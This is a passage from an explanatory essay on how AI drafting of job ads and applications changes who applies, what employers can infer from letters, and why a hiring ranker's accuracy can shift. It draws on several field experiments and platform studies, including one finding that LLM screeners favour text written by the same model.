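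This affects where else the result applies. The larger mechanism hardly applies to a parcel company that must fill forty night-shift jobs, because it is not posting out of curiosity. Easier drafting also may not lead experienced employers to post many more jobs, because on this platform they already published 92% of the posts they started, compared with 25% for newcomers.

The company risks a generic ad but can reduce that risk by giving the AI more facts. The employers in the experiment supplied only a sentence or two, whereas the parcel company's manager supplies the pay, hours and duties. In Fortune (2025), a recruiter named DeBettignies describes asking the AI why someone might not apply for a job it has drafted. It usually answers that the ad has too many bullet points, gives no reason to work there or says too little about salary and benefits. Only the employer can supply the information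 missing in the last two cases.

Job seekers also lose information about employers when every draft looks equally thorough. In the group without AI, employers who spent longer on a post usually wrote more and attracted more applicants, and Wiles thinks applicants took a long, detailed post as a sign of a serious employer. With AI, the posts employers had spent the least time on drew more applicants. In total, employers with the AI option received about 29% more applications but made the same number of hires. Wiles and Horton estimate that the loss to job seekers per post was six times the value of the time employers saved.

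### A better score and fewer hires

The platform recommends some applicants to employers based on their wages, ratings and work history. With the AI option, applications from recommended people rose from 5.0 to 5.5 per post, and their share of all applications rose by 0.9 percentage points, but hires per post fell. Wiles and Horton read this as a sign that the applicants were as good as before but fitted the jobs less well.

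If the platform had judged the AI tool by its own recommendations, it would have seen a slightly better applicant pool. This is possible because the recommendation depends on a worker's general record. In terms of the model, it measures the applicant's quality but not the distance between the applicant and the job. The platform may still recommend a highly rated web designer who answers a vague ad for an illustrator. A downstream score like this is therefore a poor check on whether an ad has reached the right people.

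The result does not show that the score misjudged any applicant. Employers who never meant to hire would have turned down even excellent applicants, and the newest version attributes most of the missing hires to such employers. The score may also have ranked the applicants to each post just as well as before. The result also does not show that the AI text attracted better workers, because the increase is small and the extra posts may have offered types of work in which more people have long records and good ratings.

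Judging the score by hires would mislead in the opposite direction. For every hundred recommended applicants, about 3.8 posts led to a hire without the AI option and 2.8 with it. If recommended people made up the same share of hires in both groups, the precision of the recommendations, measured by hires, fell by about a quarter. This could have happened without any change to the scoring rule, simply because more employers were browsing.

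Even when no AI-written text is involved, more applicants do not always lead to more hires. *Works in Progress* also summarises an experiment in which a platform assigned human assistants to help fill most of 83,017 job posts. Employers with an assistant received 13% more applications and held 35% more interviews than those without one, but hired at the same rate.

To isolate the effect of the text, a platform could ask every employer to write a full description, then randomly publish either that description or an AI version of it. Both groups would then contain the same kinds of jobs, so a difference in applicants would come from the text. Wiles and Horton's design instead measures what happens to a market when a platform makes drafting easier. That is more useful to a platform deciding whether to offer the tool, but less useful to a company that wants to know whether its ranker will still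 work on the people who answer an AI-written ad.

### Messages that mention AI

Employers may mention AI in a message a person wrote, or use AI to write a message without mentioning it. So the research on mentioning AI is about a different change from the one on the job platform.

*AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 job seekers. Participation was about a quarter lower when the message disclosed that AI had matched them with the job than when it credited a human or gave no source. An earlier draft, *Behavioral Responses to Algorithmic Matching* (Bana and Boudreau, 2023), describes how the experiment worked and reports a sample of 4,534 students at an American university.

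Each student received an email recommending one of eight short paid projects. The email was randomly assigned to say that the recommendation came from an employer's list, to say that it came from an AI matching algorithm, or to name no source. Both descriptions were true, because employers chose keywords and software searched the students' LinkedIn profiles for those keywords. Random assignment made the recommendations equally good on average in all three groups, so a difference in clicks would reflect what the email said about the source.

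Overall, 8.2% of students clicked through to the job. Mentioning AI lowered the click rate by 2.3 percentage points, while mentioning the employer made almost no difference. A click is only a sign of interest, so we can't tell from the experiment how many would have applied.

Bana and Boudreau asked employers which fields of study suited each job and found that students in those fields were as likely to lose interest as other students. An AI label in this setting would therefore shrink the pool without improving it.

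The evidence on technical background is less clear. In the 2023 draft, mentioning AI cut clicks by 4.8 points among students outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points among STEM students, but the difference between the two effects was also insignificant. According to the later abstract, participation varied with how job seekers could expect AI to affect match quality, the information used and the competition, and these relationships were strongest among people with STEM backgrounds.

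Both findings could be true. Students outside STEM may dislike AI matching in general, while STEM students think about how it affects their chances in a particular job.

### Who stays away

Hiring records leave out people who did not apply, but an online experiment can include them. In *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (2026), Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke had every participant prepare a written application before deciding whether to submit it, then had all the applications evaluated, including those that were not submitted.

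The participants chose between taking a safe payment and competing for a larger one under four arrangements: a human evaluator, ChatGPT, a human advised by ChatGPT, and ChatGPT advised by a human. An earlier task had measured how willing each person was to enter a competition.

When ChatGPT was the only evaluator, the application rate was 4.6 percentage points lower among women and 3.2 points lower among men than when a human evaluated alone. Applications also fell when humans and ChatGPT shared the evaluation.

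People who disliked competition accounted for most of the decline. The women among them received the highest scores of any group when ChatGPT was the evaluator, yet they underestimated their chances and applied least often. Competitive men kept applying regardless of the evaluator. The competitive men who applied had worse chances than those who didn't, especially under human evaluation, but not when ChatGPT made the decision. Competitive women who applied tended to be the stronger candidates under every arrangement.

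The scores come from the same kind of evaluator that deterred these women, so they indicate who would have won this contest, not who would have done a job well. Still, an employer that announces AI screening may deter the people its model would have ranked highest.

Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, found that women responded the opposite way. Between November 2021 and February 2022, they advertised a real web development job and invited job seekers to complete an application. They randomly told people that either AI software or a hiring team would assess it. When told it would be AI, women were more likely to finish the application and men less likely, which closed 36% of the gap between them. The number and quality of completed applications did not fall.

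Avery and colleagues then asked people who hire in the tech sector to rate the applications. These evaluators gave women lower scores than men when they could see names, but similar scores when the names were hidden. The gap also disappeared when they saw both the names and the AI's scores. With both effects combined, the share of women rose by 30% at the middle of the ranking and by 160% at the 90th percentile.

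| Experiment | What the AI did | Response when people learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bana and Boudreau | Matched students with short projects | Clicks fell by 2.3 points |
| Irlenbusch and colleagues | Scored written applications in an online contest | Applications fell by 4.6 points among women and 3.2 among men |
| Avery and colleagues | Assessed applicants for a real web job | More women and fewer men finished the application |

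### Why women responded differently

Men were less likely to apply in both experiments that compared the sexes, so the conflicting results are about women. Avery and colleagues attribute their result to women in tech expecting human evaluators to be biased against them. Their surveys support this, and evaluators' lower ratings of women's applications suggest that the expectation was realistic. Irlenbusch and colleagues also cite Pethig and Kroenung (2023), who found that women preferred algorithms more strongly when the human alternative was a man.

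Irlenbusch and colleagues randomly varied whether human evaluators knew participants' gender and found no effect on whether women applied to them. This suggests that expected bias does not always deter women from applying, but the contest was not set in a male-dominated field, so women may not have expected much bias.

In a survey in Avery and colleagues' study, women outside tech and STEM expressed the same intention to apply to jobs with AI assessment as women in those fields. If that is right, expected bias in tech cannot be the whole reason. However, the survey recorded only what people said they would do, whereas people in the other two experiments had to act.

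The AI's role may matter too, because a recipient who learns that software matches people with jobs might suspect that thousands of others got the same email and that the chance of success is small. Recipients have less reason to expect extra rivals if the software only assesses completed applications. Bana and Boudreau found that an email crediting the employer did not reduce clicks, which fits this idea but fits a simple dislike of AI just as well.

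People may also react differently once they have made some effort. The web job seekers had already responded to an ad when they learned who would assess them, while the students received an unsolicited email they could easily ignore. But applicants sometimes drop out later too. Most applicants invited to the AI interview in *Better Together* never completed it, and the paper lists dislike of algorithms as one possible reason.

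Two further explanations look weaker. Considering all four arrangements could have made Irlenbusch and colleagues' participants unusually aware of AI, but Bana and Boudreau's students lost interest after seeing only one email. The release of ChatGPT cannot explain the difference either. Avery and colleagues ran their trial before it, but so did other researchers who found people reluctant to trust algorithms, and Bana and Boudreau were already presenting their work in 2022.

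Expected bias is probably the best-supported explanation for how women responded in the web job trial, since both survey evidence and the evaluators' behaviour support it. But no experiment has tested it directly by offering the same message in several occupations where women expect different amounts of bias. Until one does, an employer should not assume that the tech result applies to a warehouse. The parcel company might well lose both men and women by announcing an AI assessment.

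Bana and Boudreau cite an Illinois law that requires employers to give notice when AI analyses video interviews, but employers can still decide what else to tell applicants. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2026) in which people were more willing to accept an algorithm's hiring decision after learning that it did not use gender. Work by Ip (2025) and by Awad and colleagues (2023) suggests a similar effect on applications. The possibility of a biased algorithm deterred women from applying, and a corrected algorithm closed the gender gap. Explaining how the software treats applicants could therefore change who applies, even if the software and the job stay the same.

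## Do the effects last when most invitations change the same way?

People looking for work usually see many ads together and compare them. In the trials at Uber and the German semiconductor company, researchers changed one employer's ads while its rivals' ads stayed the same, so the new wording may have worked partly because it stood out. If every employer made the same change, the wording would no longer stand out. This is an example of a spillover between messages, in which changing one message alters the effect of others that the same people see.

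### Why a small test can mislead

Suppose, with invented figures, that half the employers in a field offer flexible hours but don't mention it in their ads. These employers use gender-neutral job titles in 30% of their ads, and the others use them in 5%. A reader who sees such a title can infer an 86% chance that the employer offers flexible hours (0.30 ÷ 0.35).

Now suppose that a drafting tool puts gender-neutral titles into 80% of all ads, regardless of the employer. These titles then appear in 86% of the flexible employers' ads and 81% of the others'. The reader's estimate falls to 51%, almost the same as before reading the ad, although the title and the employer are unchanged.

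A test at one company cannot show whether the effect of new wording in job ads lasts when most employers adopt it. Let *Y*(new, *s*) be the share of women among applicants to an ad with the new wording when a share *s* of the surrounding ads also has it, and let *Y*(old, *s*) be the same for an ad with the old wording. If none of the surrounding ads has the new wording, the company's test estimates *Y*(new, 0) − *Y*(old, 0). The effect of a change by every employer is *Y*(new, 1) − *Y*(old, 0). To estimate that, researchers have to vary *s*, which requires ads from many employers.

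Messages can also interfere with one another through the data on which later models train, but here the interference comes from readers' comparisons.

### An experiment on a whole job board

In *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, a 2023 working paper revised in February 2026, Del Carpio and Fujiwara varied the wording of ads across an entire job board. The board, Get on Board, advertises tech jobs in Latin America, where women make up about 7% of the tech workforce. Employers writing in Spanish traditionally use the masculine form of a job title for everyone, as in German.

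All 2,535 ads submitted to the board between 17 April and 27 November 2020 entered the experiment. Each had a 50% chance of extra editing by the platform's staff. The editors replaced masculine words with neutral phrases where they could and otherwise gave both the feminine and masculine forms, so *ingeniero* (engineer) became *ingeniera/o*. Companies could refuse the editing, but only two did. Applicants did not know about the experiment and probably assumed that each company had chosen its own words.

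Most users of the board search by job title, and the results show ads with similar titles, roughly from newest to oldest, regardless of the user's history. Del Carpio and Fujiwara therefore sorted the titles into 16 groups and counted two ads as neighbours if they were in the same group and appeared within three days of each other. For example, if a designer ad had seven neighbours and the platform had edited three of them, its share of edited neighbours was 43%.

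This share was random because the platform randomized each ad separately. More than half the ads had ten neighbours or fewer, so the share varied widely by chance. It averaged about 20% in the quarter of ads with the lowest shares and about 80% in the quarter with the highest.

The main analysis covers 104,680 applications to 2,201 ads, half of which were edited. In the quarter of ads with the fewest edited neighbours, editing raised women's share of applicants by 3.7 percentage points. The average share for unedited ads was 14.6%. Most of the rise seems to have come from more women applying rather than fewer men. In the other three quarters, the estimated effects were slightly negative and not statistically significant. The average effect across all ads was −0.1 points, and the data rule out an average increase of much more than one point.

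The share of women applying to unedited ads did not fall as the platform edited more of their neighbours, so the additional women in the lowest quarter were probably new applicants rather than people the edited ads had drawn away from other ads. The results also suggest that a change across the whole board would have little short-run effect, because when most neighbours were edited, edited and unedited ads attracted similar shares of women, close to the share for an unedited ad with few edited neighbours.

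The positive result comes from a quarter of the sample in a trial with no overall effect, and testing enough subgroups will usually produce an effect in one of them by chance. The trial's registered summary in *Do Gender-Neutral Job Ads Promote Diversity?* (Del Carpio and Fujiwara, 2020) describes the aim as measuring effects on the number, quality and gender of applicants, and does not mention neighbouring ads.

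However, several checks support the result. The pattern disappeared when Del Carpio and Fujiwara replaced an ad's actual neighbours with ads posted one or two months later. The effect also shrank towards zero as they widened the three-day window to include ads that readers were less likely to see together. A causal forest, a machine-learning method for identifying the characteristics that best predict where a treatment works, ranked the share of edited neighbours first.

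The size of the effect is less certain. For the overall average to be −0.1, the effect in the other three quarters must average about −1.4 points. If the wording only stopped being informative, its effect should fade to zero, not below it, so some of the difference between the groups of ads may be noise.

The wording was also rare only in comparison with edited ads. Even without editing, 43.5% of ads had no gendered words in the title or job description, compared with more than 85% of edited ads. When a fifth of an ad's neighbours had been edited, about half of all its neighbours would have had no gendered words there. Many of these probably had English titles, which do not show gender, so the lack of gendered words would not have looked deliberate. The effect of a feature may therefore depend on how many ads visibly display it, which is harder to count than how many have it.

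The parcel company's applicant pool can therefore change even if its own ad stays the same. If it adopts an unusual phrase and women's share of applicants rises from 15% to 18%, the share may fall back once its rivals adopt the phrase too. The company would not find the cause by looking only at its own ads.

### What readers infer from a contrast

Del Carpio and Fujiwara ran a second experiment to find out what women learn from the wording. They surveyed 546 graduates of Laboratoria, a non-profit that trains women in Latin America for tech jobs. Each woman saw two invented ads in random order, one with gender-neutral wording and one with masculine wording. The women knew the ads were invented, but their answers would influence which jobs Laboratoria recommended to them, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

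Gender-neutral wording raised the women's stated likelihood of applying by 0.54 points on a ten-point scale, from an average of 5.2. It raised their ratings of the company's inclusiveness by 25% and of its work-life balance by 10%. It barely changed their view of whether they met the requirements, which the ads stated. The women therefore seem to have used the wording to guess at what the ads didn't mention.

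The wording affected ratings of the second ad much more than ratings of the first for nine of the eleven questions. A woman judging the second ad had just seen the other form, so she could notice the difference. The effects of two other randomly varied features, remote work and a diversity statement, did not depend on the order in the same way.

The effect on the second ad may have been larger because the women learned how common the wording was, or because the difference caught their attention. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but under either one the effect would weaken if every ad used the same wording.

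This question is hard to answer with survey experiments that always show readers contrasting versions. In *What Job Would You Apply To?*, 5,679 people in five Latin American countries compared differently worded ads for the same job, and inclusive language increased women's stated interest in applying. Women may therefore prefer the inclusive ad when both kinds are available, but the experiment did not measure how many would apply if every ad were inclusive.

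### How much recruiting text AI writes

It is unclear how much of the text in the ads and messages that people see together is AI-written, because most surveys count employers rather than ads or messages. The recruitment company iHire (2025) surveyed 529 US employers and found that 25.9% used AI in recruiting, up from 14.7% in 2024 and 4.9% in 2023. Writing job ads was the most common use, reported by 73.0% of the employers using AI (about 19% of all those surveyed), followed by composing messages to candidates, at 68.6% (about 18% of all those surveyed).

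The 2026 poll of hiring managers in CPA Practice Advisor has higher figures than iHire's, including 28% who used AI to communicate with candidates. In a 2026 Resume Genius survey, 87% of hiring managers used AI in at least one part of recruitment, but this includes tasks such as scheduling interviews. Among British charity recruiters surveyed by CharityJob (2026), 30% had used AI in recruitment, up from 16% a year earlier, and writing job descriptions was one of the three main uses.

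Large employers post more ads and are more likely to use AI. SHRM found that 60% of its largest organisations used AI in HR, compared with 33% of small ones. The earlier estimate for LinkedIn vacancies counts ads instead of employers, but it uses text only up to 2024, so it is probably too low for 2026.

Uptake can be much higher on a platform with its own drafting tool, as it was in Wiles and Horton's experiment. Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, has an assistant that writes job posts for clients (Eurofound, 2025). Many of the posts a freelancer compares on such a site could therefore come from the same tool.

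There is even less evidence on how similar the texts have become. Wiles and Horton found only a small increase in similarity between posts on one platform, and no one appears to have measured it for the job market as a whole.

Research on other kinds of writing suggests that AI-written invitations might become more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reviews studies that found AI-written texts less varied than human ones. In an analysis of 2,200 college admissions essays, each additional human essay contributed more new ideas than each additional essay by OpenAI's GPT-4, and changing the prompts and settings did not remove the difference. In an experiment, people who used ChatGPT each had more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike because the model suggested similar ones to different users. Job ads might converge less than essays because each employer has to supply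 its own pay, duties and location.

### What carries over to AI-written outreach

In Del Carpio and Fujiwara's experiment, human editors made one visible change to the wording of ads on one job board in 2020. The change attracted more women only when few neighbouring ads had it. The experiment did not involve AI, so it is an inference that the effects of AI-written ads would fade in the same way as more employers used AI.

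The effects seem most likely to fade for features that readers treat as a sign of something else. A warm tone, a long and careful description or a sentence about inclusion may suggest a considerate employer as long as some employers take the trouble to write it and others don't. The effects of new facts seem less likely to fade. If an AI tool prompted every employer to state the salary, applicants would know more about every job and could use that information even though no ad stood out.

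Personalised recruiting messages may or may not keep their advantage once most messages are personalised. LinkedIn reported in 2024 that candidates accepted AI-assisted messages 40% more often than others, according to HR Brew's *LinkedIn’s new AI tool for recruiters is making TA easier* (2024). The figure comes from ordinary use of a new tool, without random assignment, so recruiters who adopted it early may have written better messages anyway. Some of the advantage might also have come from candidates receiving a personalised message when most messages were not personalised.

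Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot*, reported that LinkedIn has since released a second version of its Hiring Assistant with better personalisation. If many recruiters send messages tailored in this way, candidates may no longer take tailoring as a sign of personal interest, and they could start to recognise the style. Rijo (2026), in *52% of professionals delete cold outreach unread, Firmable finds*, described a survey of 1,009 full-time workers for the vendor Firmable, in which 63% rejected pitches that looked mass-sent and 61% distrusted AI-written ones. The survey asked about unsolicited pitches in general, so people may be more patient with a message about a job.

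Uniform text can also change applicant pools by leaving things out, and this effect does not necessarily fade as the text spreads. The Chinese job board in Kuhn and Shen's study removed employers' explicit requests for men or women from every ad at once. For jobs that had requested men, women's share of applicants still rose by about five percentage points, from 5.6%.

Card, Colella and Lalive (2024) studied an Austrian reform that largely ended gender requests in job ads. For jobs that had requested men, the probability that the employer hired a woman rose by five percentage points, from 3%. Del Carpio and Fujiwara attribute the contrast with their own result to how distinctive the requests were, since only 12.5% of Chinese ads and 20% of Austrian ads had asked for men. Another reason may be that, without the requests, women could no longer tell which employers did not welcome them.

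AI drafts could have the same effect by leaving out information. Suppose that local warehouses all have a language model write their job ads from short notes, and none of the ads mentions how heavy the parcels are. People who cannot lift them would then apply to every warehouse, and each would have more applicants who are likely to leave, even if no ad stood out from the others.

To test whether the effects of AI drafting fade as more employers use it, a platform could offer AI drafts to a small share of employers in some occupations and to most employers in others. It would then compare AI-written ads with other ads within each occupation, and applicant pools between occupations. A trial that split employers evenly across the whole site would miss the difference between low and high use, as the average in Del Carpio and Fujiwara's trial did.

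A longer trial might also give a different answer. Del Carpio and Fujiwara suggest that inclusive language could eventually persuade more women that tech is worth training for. Their designs could not detect this effect. The first experiment ran for about seven months, which is too short for a woman who sees inclusive ads to choose a degree, finish it and apply for a job.

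## What happens when applicants also write with AI?

Applicants, like employers, can use language models to write a letter for each job, rewrite a résumé or even send the application. This changes the employer's data, apart from any effect of the ad's wording. Applying takes less effort, so different people apply and they apply more often. Employers also learn less about applicants from letters and résumés, because applicants put less of their own effort into them.

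### More applications per job

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) compares about 61,000 posts for coding jobs on the platform Freelancer from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The average number of applications per post rose from 28.9 to 62.7, and the share sent by people not yet hired on the platform rose from 12.5% to 20.7%.

Companies that sell hiring software also report increases, though of very different sizes. Recruiters using Ashby's software handled about 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021 (Walker, 2026, *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*). Employ counted 257.6 applications per job in 2025, up from 207.2 in 2024 (HR Dive, 2026). iCIMS (2025) reported only 33 applicants per opening, up 9% in a year. These companies serve different employers, so the levels aren't comparable. Ashby's figure would also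 rise if employers hired fewer people from the same number of applications.

AI is only one possible cause of the rise in applications. *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications* (Burleigh, 2026) also reported that US job openings had fallen to a five-month low in August and that monthly hiring was near a ten-year low, excluding the pandemic. People apply for more jobs when jobs are scarce, but AI also makes applying much easier. The head of Greenhouse, another hiring software company, told Fortune (2026) that a tool costing about $20 will automatically apply to every job on the company's platform.

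If the parcel company had 1,200 applicants instead of 600 and still hired 40, it would know the 90-day outcome for 3.3% of applicants, down from 6.7%. An application would also be weaker evidence that the person wants this particular job.

### Why a tailored letter used to be informative

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how an act that takes time or money can reveal something about the person who does it. Suppose the parcel company asks applicants why they want night work. A specific, convincing answer takes an hour for someone who knows warehouses and means to stay, and three hours for someone who has to invent reasons. If the better chance of a job is worth two hours' work, only people who mean to stay will write one. The company can then infer that an applicant who wrote such an answer means to stay, whatever reasons it gives.

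The pattern is less clear-cut among real applicants. Suppose that 100 of 200 applicants would stay for 90 days and 100 would not. Before AI, 60 of the stayers and 20 of the leavers send a tailored letter, and the rest send a standard one. Stayers account for 75% of the tailored letters (60 ÷ 80) and 33% of the standard ones (40 ÷ 120). With AI, 90 stayers and 80 leavers send a tailored letter. Stayers now account for only 53% of the tailored letters (90 ÷ 170), although the applicants are the same and just as many would stay.

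Galdin and Silbert found a similar change on Freelancer. They had a language model grade how closely each letter addressed its job post, from 0 to 18, and measured effort by the time between opening the post and applying. Before ChatGPT, applicants spent only about a minute and a half on average, but those who spent longer wrote better letters. Among the people employers hired, those who had put in more effort were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

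Employers gave letters less weight after ChatGPT. Before it, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, a letter one standard deviation better raised an applicant's chances as much as asking for $25.67 less. By 2024, that figure had fallen to $14.85. Among letters written with Freelancer's own AI tool, those that applicants spent more time on tended to get lower grades.

The letters also stopped predicting results. Before ChatGPT, each extra point on the scale was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of a five-star completion. Afterwards the link was essentially zero, and the later sample, though smaller, is large enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one. Time spent on the application predicted completion almost as well as before, but employers can't see it. These results cover only applicants who were hired, which probably makes the earlier link look weaker than it was.

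### Who gains from the tool

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye studied Freelancer's letter-writing tool. The platform launched it without warning on 19 April 2023 for workers with more expensive memberships. One click produced a letter from the job post, and employers couldn't tell who had used the tool. The researchers compared changes over time among workers with and without access to it (a difference-in-differences design). They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post.

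Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations. Access to it raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by 0.43 percentage points, from a base of 7.02%. The estimated effect of using it was 3.56 points, or about half the base rate. Cui and colleagues report that both callback results are significant at the 10% level but not at 5%. The effect on callbacks faded after two months, although the letters stayed just as tailored. Some of the measured gain may be callbacks that workers without the tool lost, since the two groups compete for the same jobs. The effect on job offers was too imprecise to interpret.

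Workers who had written generic letters improved the most. According to the paper's introduction, the best writers gained half as much as the weakest, but its detailed results show they gained 27% less than the weakest.

Across the whole market, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51% after the launch, and the link between tailoring and offers fell by 79%. Cui and colleagues explain this with a model in which a letter's quality *h* is the sum of the worker's ability *q*, a fixed boost *A* if AI helped, and chance. An employer who sees only the letter expects an ability of

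E[*q* | *h*] = *μ* + *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²) × (*h* − *μ* − *A* × *g*(*h*)),

where *μ* is average ability, *τ*² and *σ*² are the variances of ability and chance, and *g*(*h*) is the probability that AI helped with a letter of that quality. Better letters are more likely to have had help, so the employer discounts them most. Suppose average ability is 0, both variances are 1, the boost is 1 and half the workers have AI. A letter of quality 2 would have implied an ability of 1 before AI, but implies only 0.66 afterwards. The discount also applies to people who wrote such a letter themselves.

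This mechanism probably explains only part of the fall. In the model, if AI wrote one letter in six and raised each by 1.36 standard deviations, the link between letters and ability would weaken by about a fifth. Some workers also used ChatGPT outside the platform, which the data don't record. Employers may also have discounted tailored letters more than they needed to.

Employers turned partly to workers' review scores, whose link with callbacks rose by 5%. The share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project did not noticeably change. Cui and colleagues call this result preliminary, and note that first-time job seekers have no review score.

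Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without letters to estimate how the mix of people hired might change. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, while the share of jobs filled fell by only 1.5%. Much of this happened because abler workers tended to need higher pay, so they lost out when price mattered more. It also happened because visible characteristics such as reputation explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, which made them a poor substitute for letters.

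The 19% and 14% come from a simulation. The researchers inferred ability from how much workers bid and how hard they worked on their letters. The simulation also removes all information from letters, whereas employers still placed some value on them in 2024. Still, the two studies are compatible, because the number of hires could stay nearly the same while the people hired became less able, and an employer who counted only hires would not notice the change.

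### Why help with a résumé did no visible harm

An earlier experiment points the other way. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers’ resumes increases hires*, studied nearly half a million newcomers to an online labour market and gave a random half of them a tool that corrects and improves writing. Those with the tool were 8% more likely to be hired. The 2023 draft by van Inwegen (now Wiles), Munyikwa and Horton describes the trial in more detail.

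The trial ran in June and July 2021, before ChatGPT. The tool underlined errors and suggested changes to spelling, grammar and style in each person's profile, which serves as a résumé on the platform. People with the tool didn't send more applications, so the extra hires came from how employers responded to the text. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in hires is 3% to 13%.

Good writing might help an applicant for two reasons. On the "signaling view", it is evidence of ability, so a tool that improves everyone's writing would leave employers disappointed with the people they hire. On the "clarity view", it only makes the facts easier to find, so the tool helps both employers and applicants. Employers in the study privately rated the workers they hired at 8.84 out of 10 with the tool and 8.835 without it, which supports the clarity view.

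However, that comparison is a weak test of the extra hires, because they made up only about one in fourteen hires in the group with the tool. If employers had rated each of them a full point lower, the average would have fallen by 0.07, which is within the reported margin of error of about 0.1. The researchers calculated that they would probably have noticed if the extra hires were 0.2 standard deviations worse, but the reported margin suggests the test is less sensitive than that.

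The kind of help may matter more. A spelling tool leaves the applicant to decide what to write, while a drafting tool also supplies the content, including reasons why the applicant suits the job. On Freelancer, that was the part that used to take effort. Workers there submitted more than 75% of AI-written letters within a minute of clicking the button, so they rarely added much of their own. When the same worker spent 3.5 minutes longer on an AI draft, the chance of winning the job was 0.31 percentage points higher, from a base of about 0.6%. Workers may have spent longer on jobs that suited them, so the editing may not have caused the improvement.

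In a Dutch experiment on full drafting, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (*Labor Market Signals*) had 137 students write a letter to one of four large companies in spring 2024, and let a random group use ChatGPT. Real recruiters who didn't know about the two groups rated the ChatGPT letters more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, and weaker applicants gained the most. But the recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the ChatGPT users. With so few students, the trial could have missed a modest effect.

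The ratings of each part suggest why. ChatGPT improved standard passages such as introductions and conclusions but did little for applicants' explanations of their motivation, which recruiters cared about more. It cut grammatical errors by 39% but used longer words, so the letters seemed no clearer overall. The students also had less to gain from corrections than the newcomers in 2021, since their error rate without help was 2.8%, compared with 8.0% for the newcomers.

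Recruiters in 2024 also knew that many applicants used ChatGPT, whereas employers in 2021 had little reason to suspect that software had written a profile. In a second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at identifying the AI-assisted letters. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues told them which letters had AI help, the recruiters rated the best unassisted letters higher.

An AI writing tool can clarify some facts about an applicant and hide others, depending partly on what the employer asks for. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) models an employer who announces a hiring rule, after which applicants decide how much to polish their materials. The rule therefore influences what the employer can learn from them. An employer that rewards polish will receive more polished materials, some of them from people who are merely good at using AI.

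### When AI reads what AI wrote

Employers also use language models to read applications, and these models may prefer some writers' text for reasons unrelated to the applicant. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite only the opening summaries of 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI tools were common. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After controls for quality, the major models were 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to choose their own summary than the human one. A gap of 82 points means that the model chose its own summary in about 91% of pairs.

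In simulated hiring across 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people with human-written résumés. The models saw only the résumé summaries, so the bias is probably weaker in practice. Simple changes, such as telling the model to ignore who wrote the text, reduced the bias by 17% to 63%.

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when every applicant uses AI in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. Eleven models wrote letters for fifty candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models graded them, producing 414,000 evaluations. When the graders saw only the letter, they broadly agreed on which models wrote best. On a ten-point scale, the average preference for a model's letters ranged from 0.45 points above a grader's usual score to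 0.53 points below it. Two small models that people can run free on a laptop ranked at or near the bottom.

The preference shrank a great deal once the graders also saw the candidate's CV, with the largest average advantage falling to 0.12 points, but it could still affect who got through. Pagan and colleagues took the 25 strongest candidates for a job and gave them letters from one of the laptop models, then gave the 25 weaker candidates letters from a model that graders liked. In the worst pairing, about two of the 25 strong candidates lost their place because of the choice of model. The researchers assigned the candidates to the jobs, so the letters may differ from those of people who chose to apply.

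Xu and colleagues suggest that if such advantages lasted over repeated hiring rounds, the favoured style could become entrenched among applicants. This is a conjecture, since neither team followed applicants from one round to the next. Applicants would have to find out which style wins, although rejected ones seldom learn why, and employers would have to keep using graders with similar preferences. Those preferences shifted even within the 2026 study, where letters by GPT-4o-mini fell from second place to slightly below average once the graders saw the CV. But all nine graders gave higher scores to letters that closely matched the job ad, which could push applicants in the same direction whichever model an employer uses.

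### Old tests and new letters

Suppose the parcel company fitted its ranker before AI tools spread, using the 200 applicants in the earlier example, of whom 75% of those with tailored letters stayed and 33% of the others did. If 170 of the next 200 applicants send tailored letters, the ranker would predict that about 138 people will stay, but only 100 would. This is concept shift, because the relationship between sending a tailored letter and staying has changed.

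Retesting the ranker on the old applications would not reveal the problem, because the letters in that set are still informative. The new letters might not reveal it either. On Freelancer, the spread of letter scores widened after ChatGPT, from a standard deviation of 2.96 to 4.63, even though employers complain that applications now look alike. A ranker that used those scores would still separate applicants clearly, but the scores would no longer predict how the job would go.

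The company would need outcomes for recent hires, and even these can be hard to interpret. In Employ's data, the share of new hires still in the job after three months fell from 93.9% in 2024 to 84.6% in 2025, which suggests worse matches, but first-year turnover also fell, from 23.7% to 12.1%, which suggests better ones. The data don't show whether applicants' use of AI affected either figure.

Dropping the letter from the ranker would remove one outdated feature but give more weight to work history, which newcomers lack. Keeping it gives outreach another way to affect the ranker, because drafting tools write the letter from the job ad. If the company has AI rewrite its ad, the letters will change even if the same people apply, and a grader that rewards similarity to the ad may score them differently. No one appears to have measured this effect. A company that compared its ranker's results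 under the old and new ads would be testing it on different letters as well as different people.

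## How can a model's scores change when the model has not?

When a company changes its ad, its ranker's precision and AUC can rise or fall even if the ranker stays the same, because it is now tested on different applicants. The size of the change is a poor guide to whether the company has a problem. The applicant numbers in the worked examples here are invented.

### Precision and the base rate

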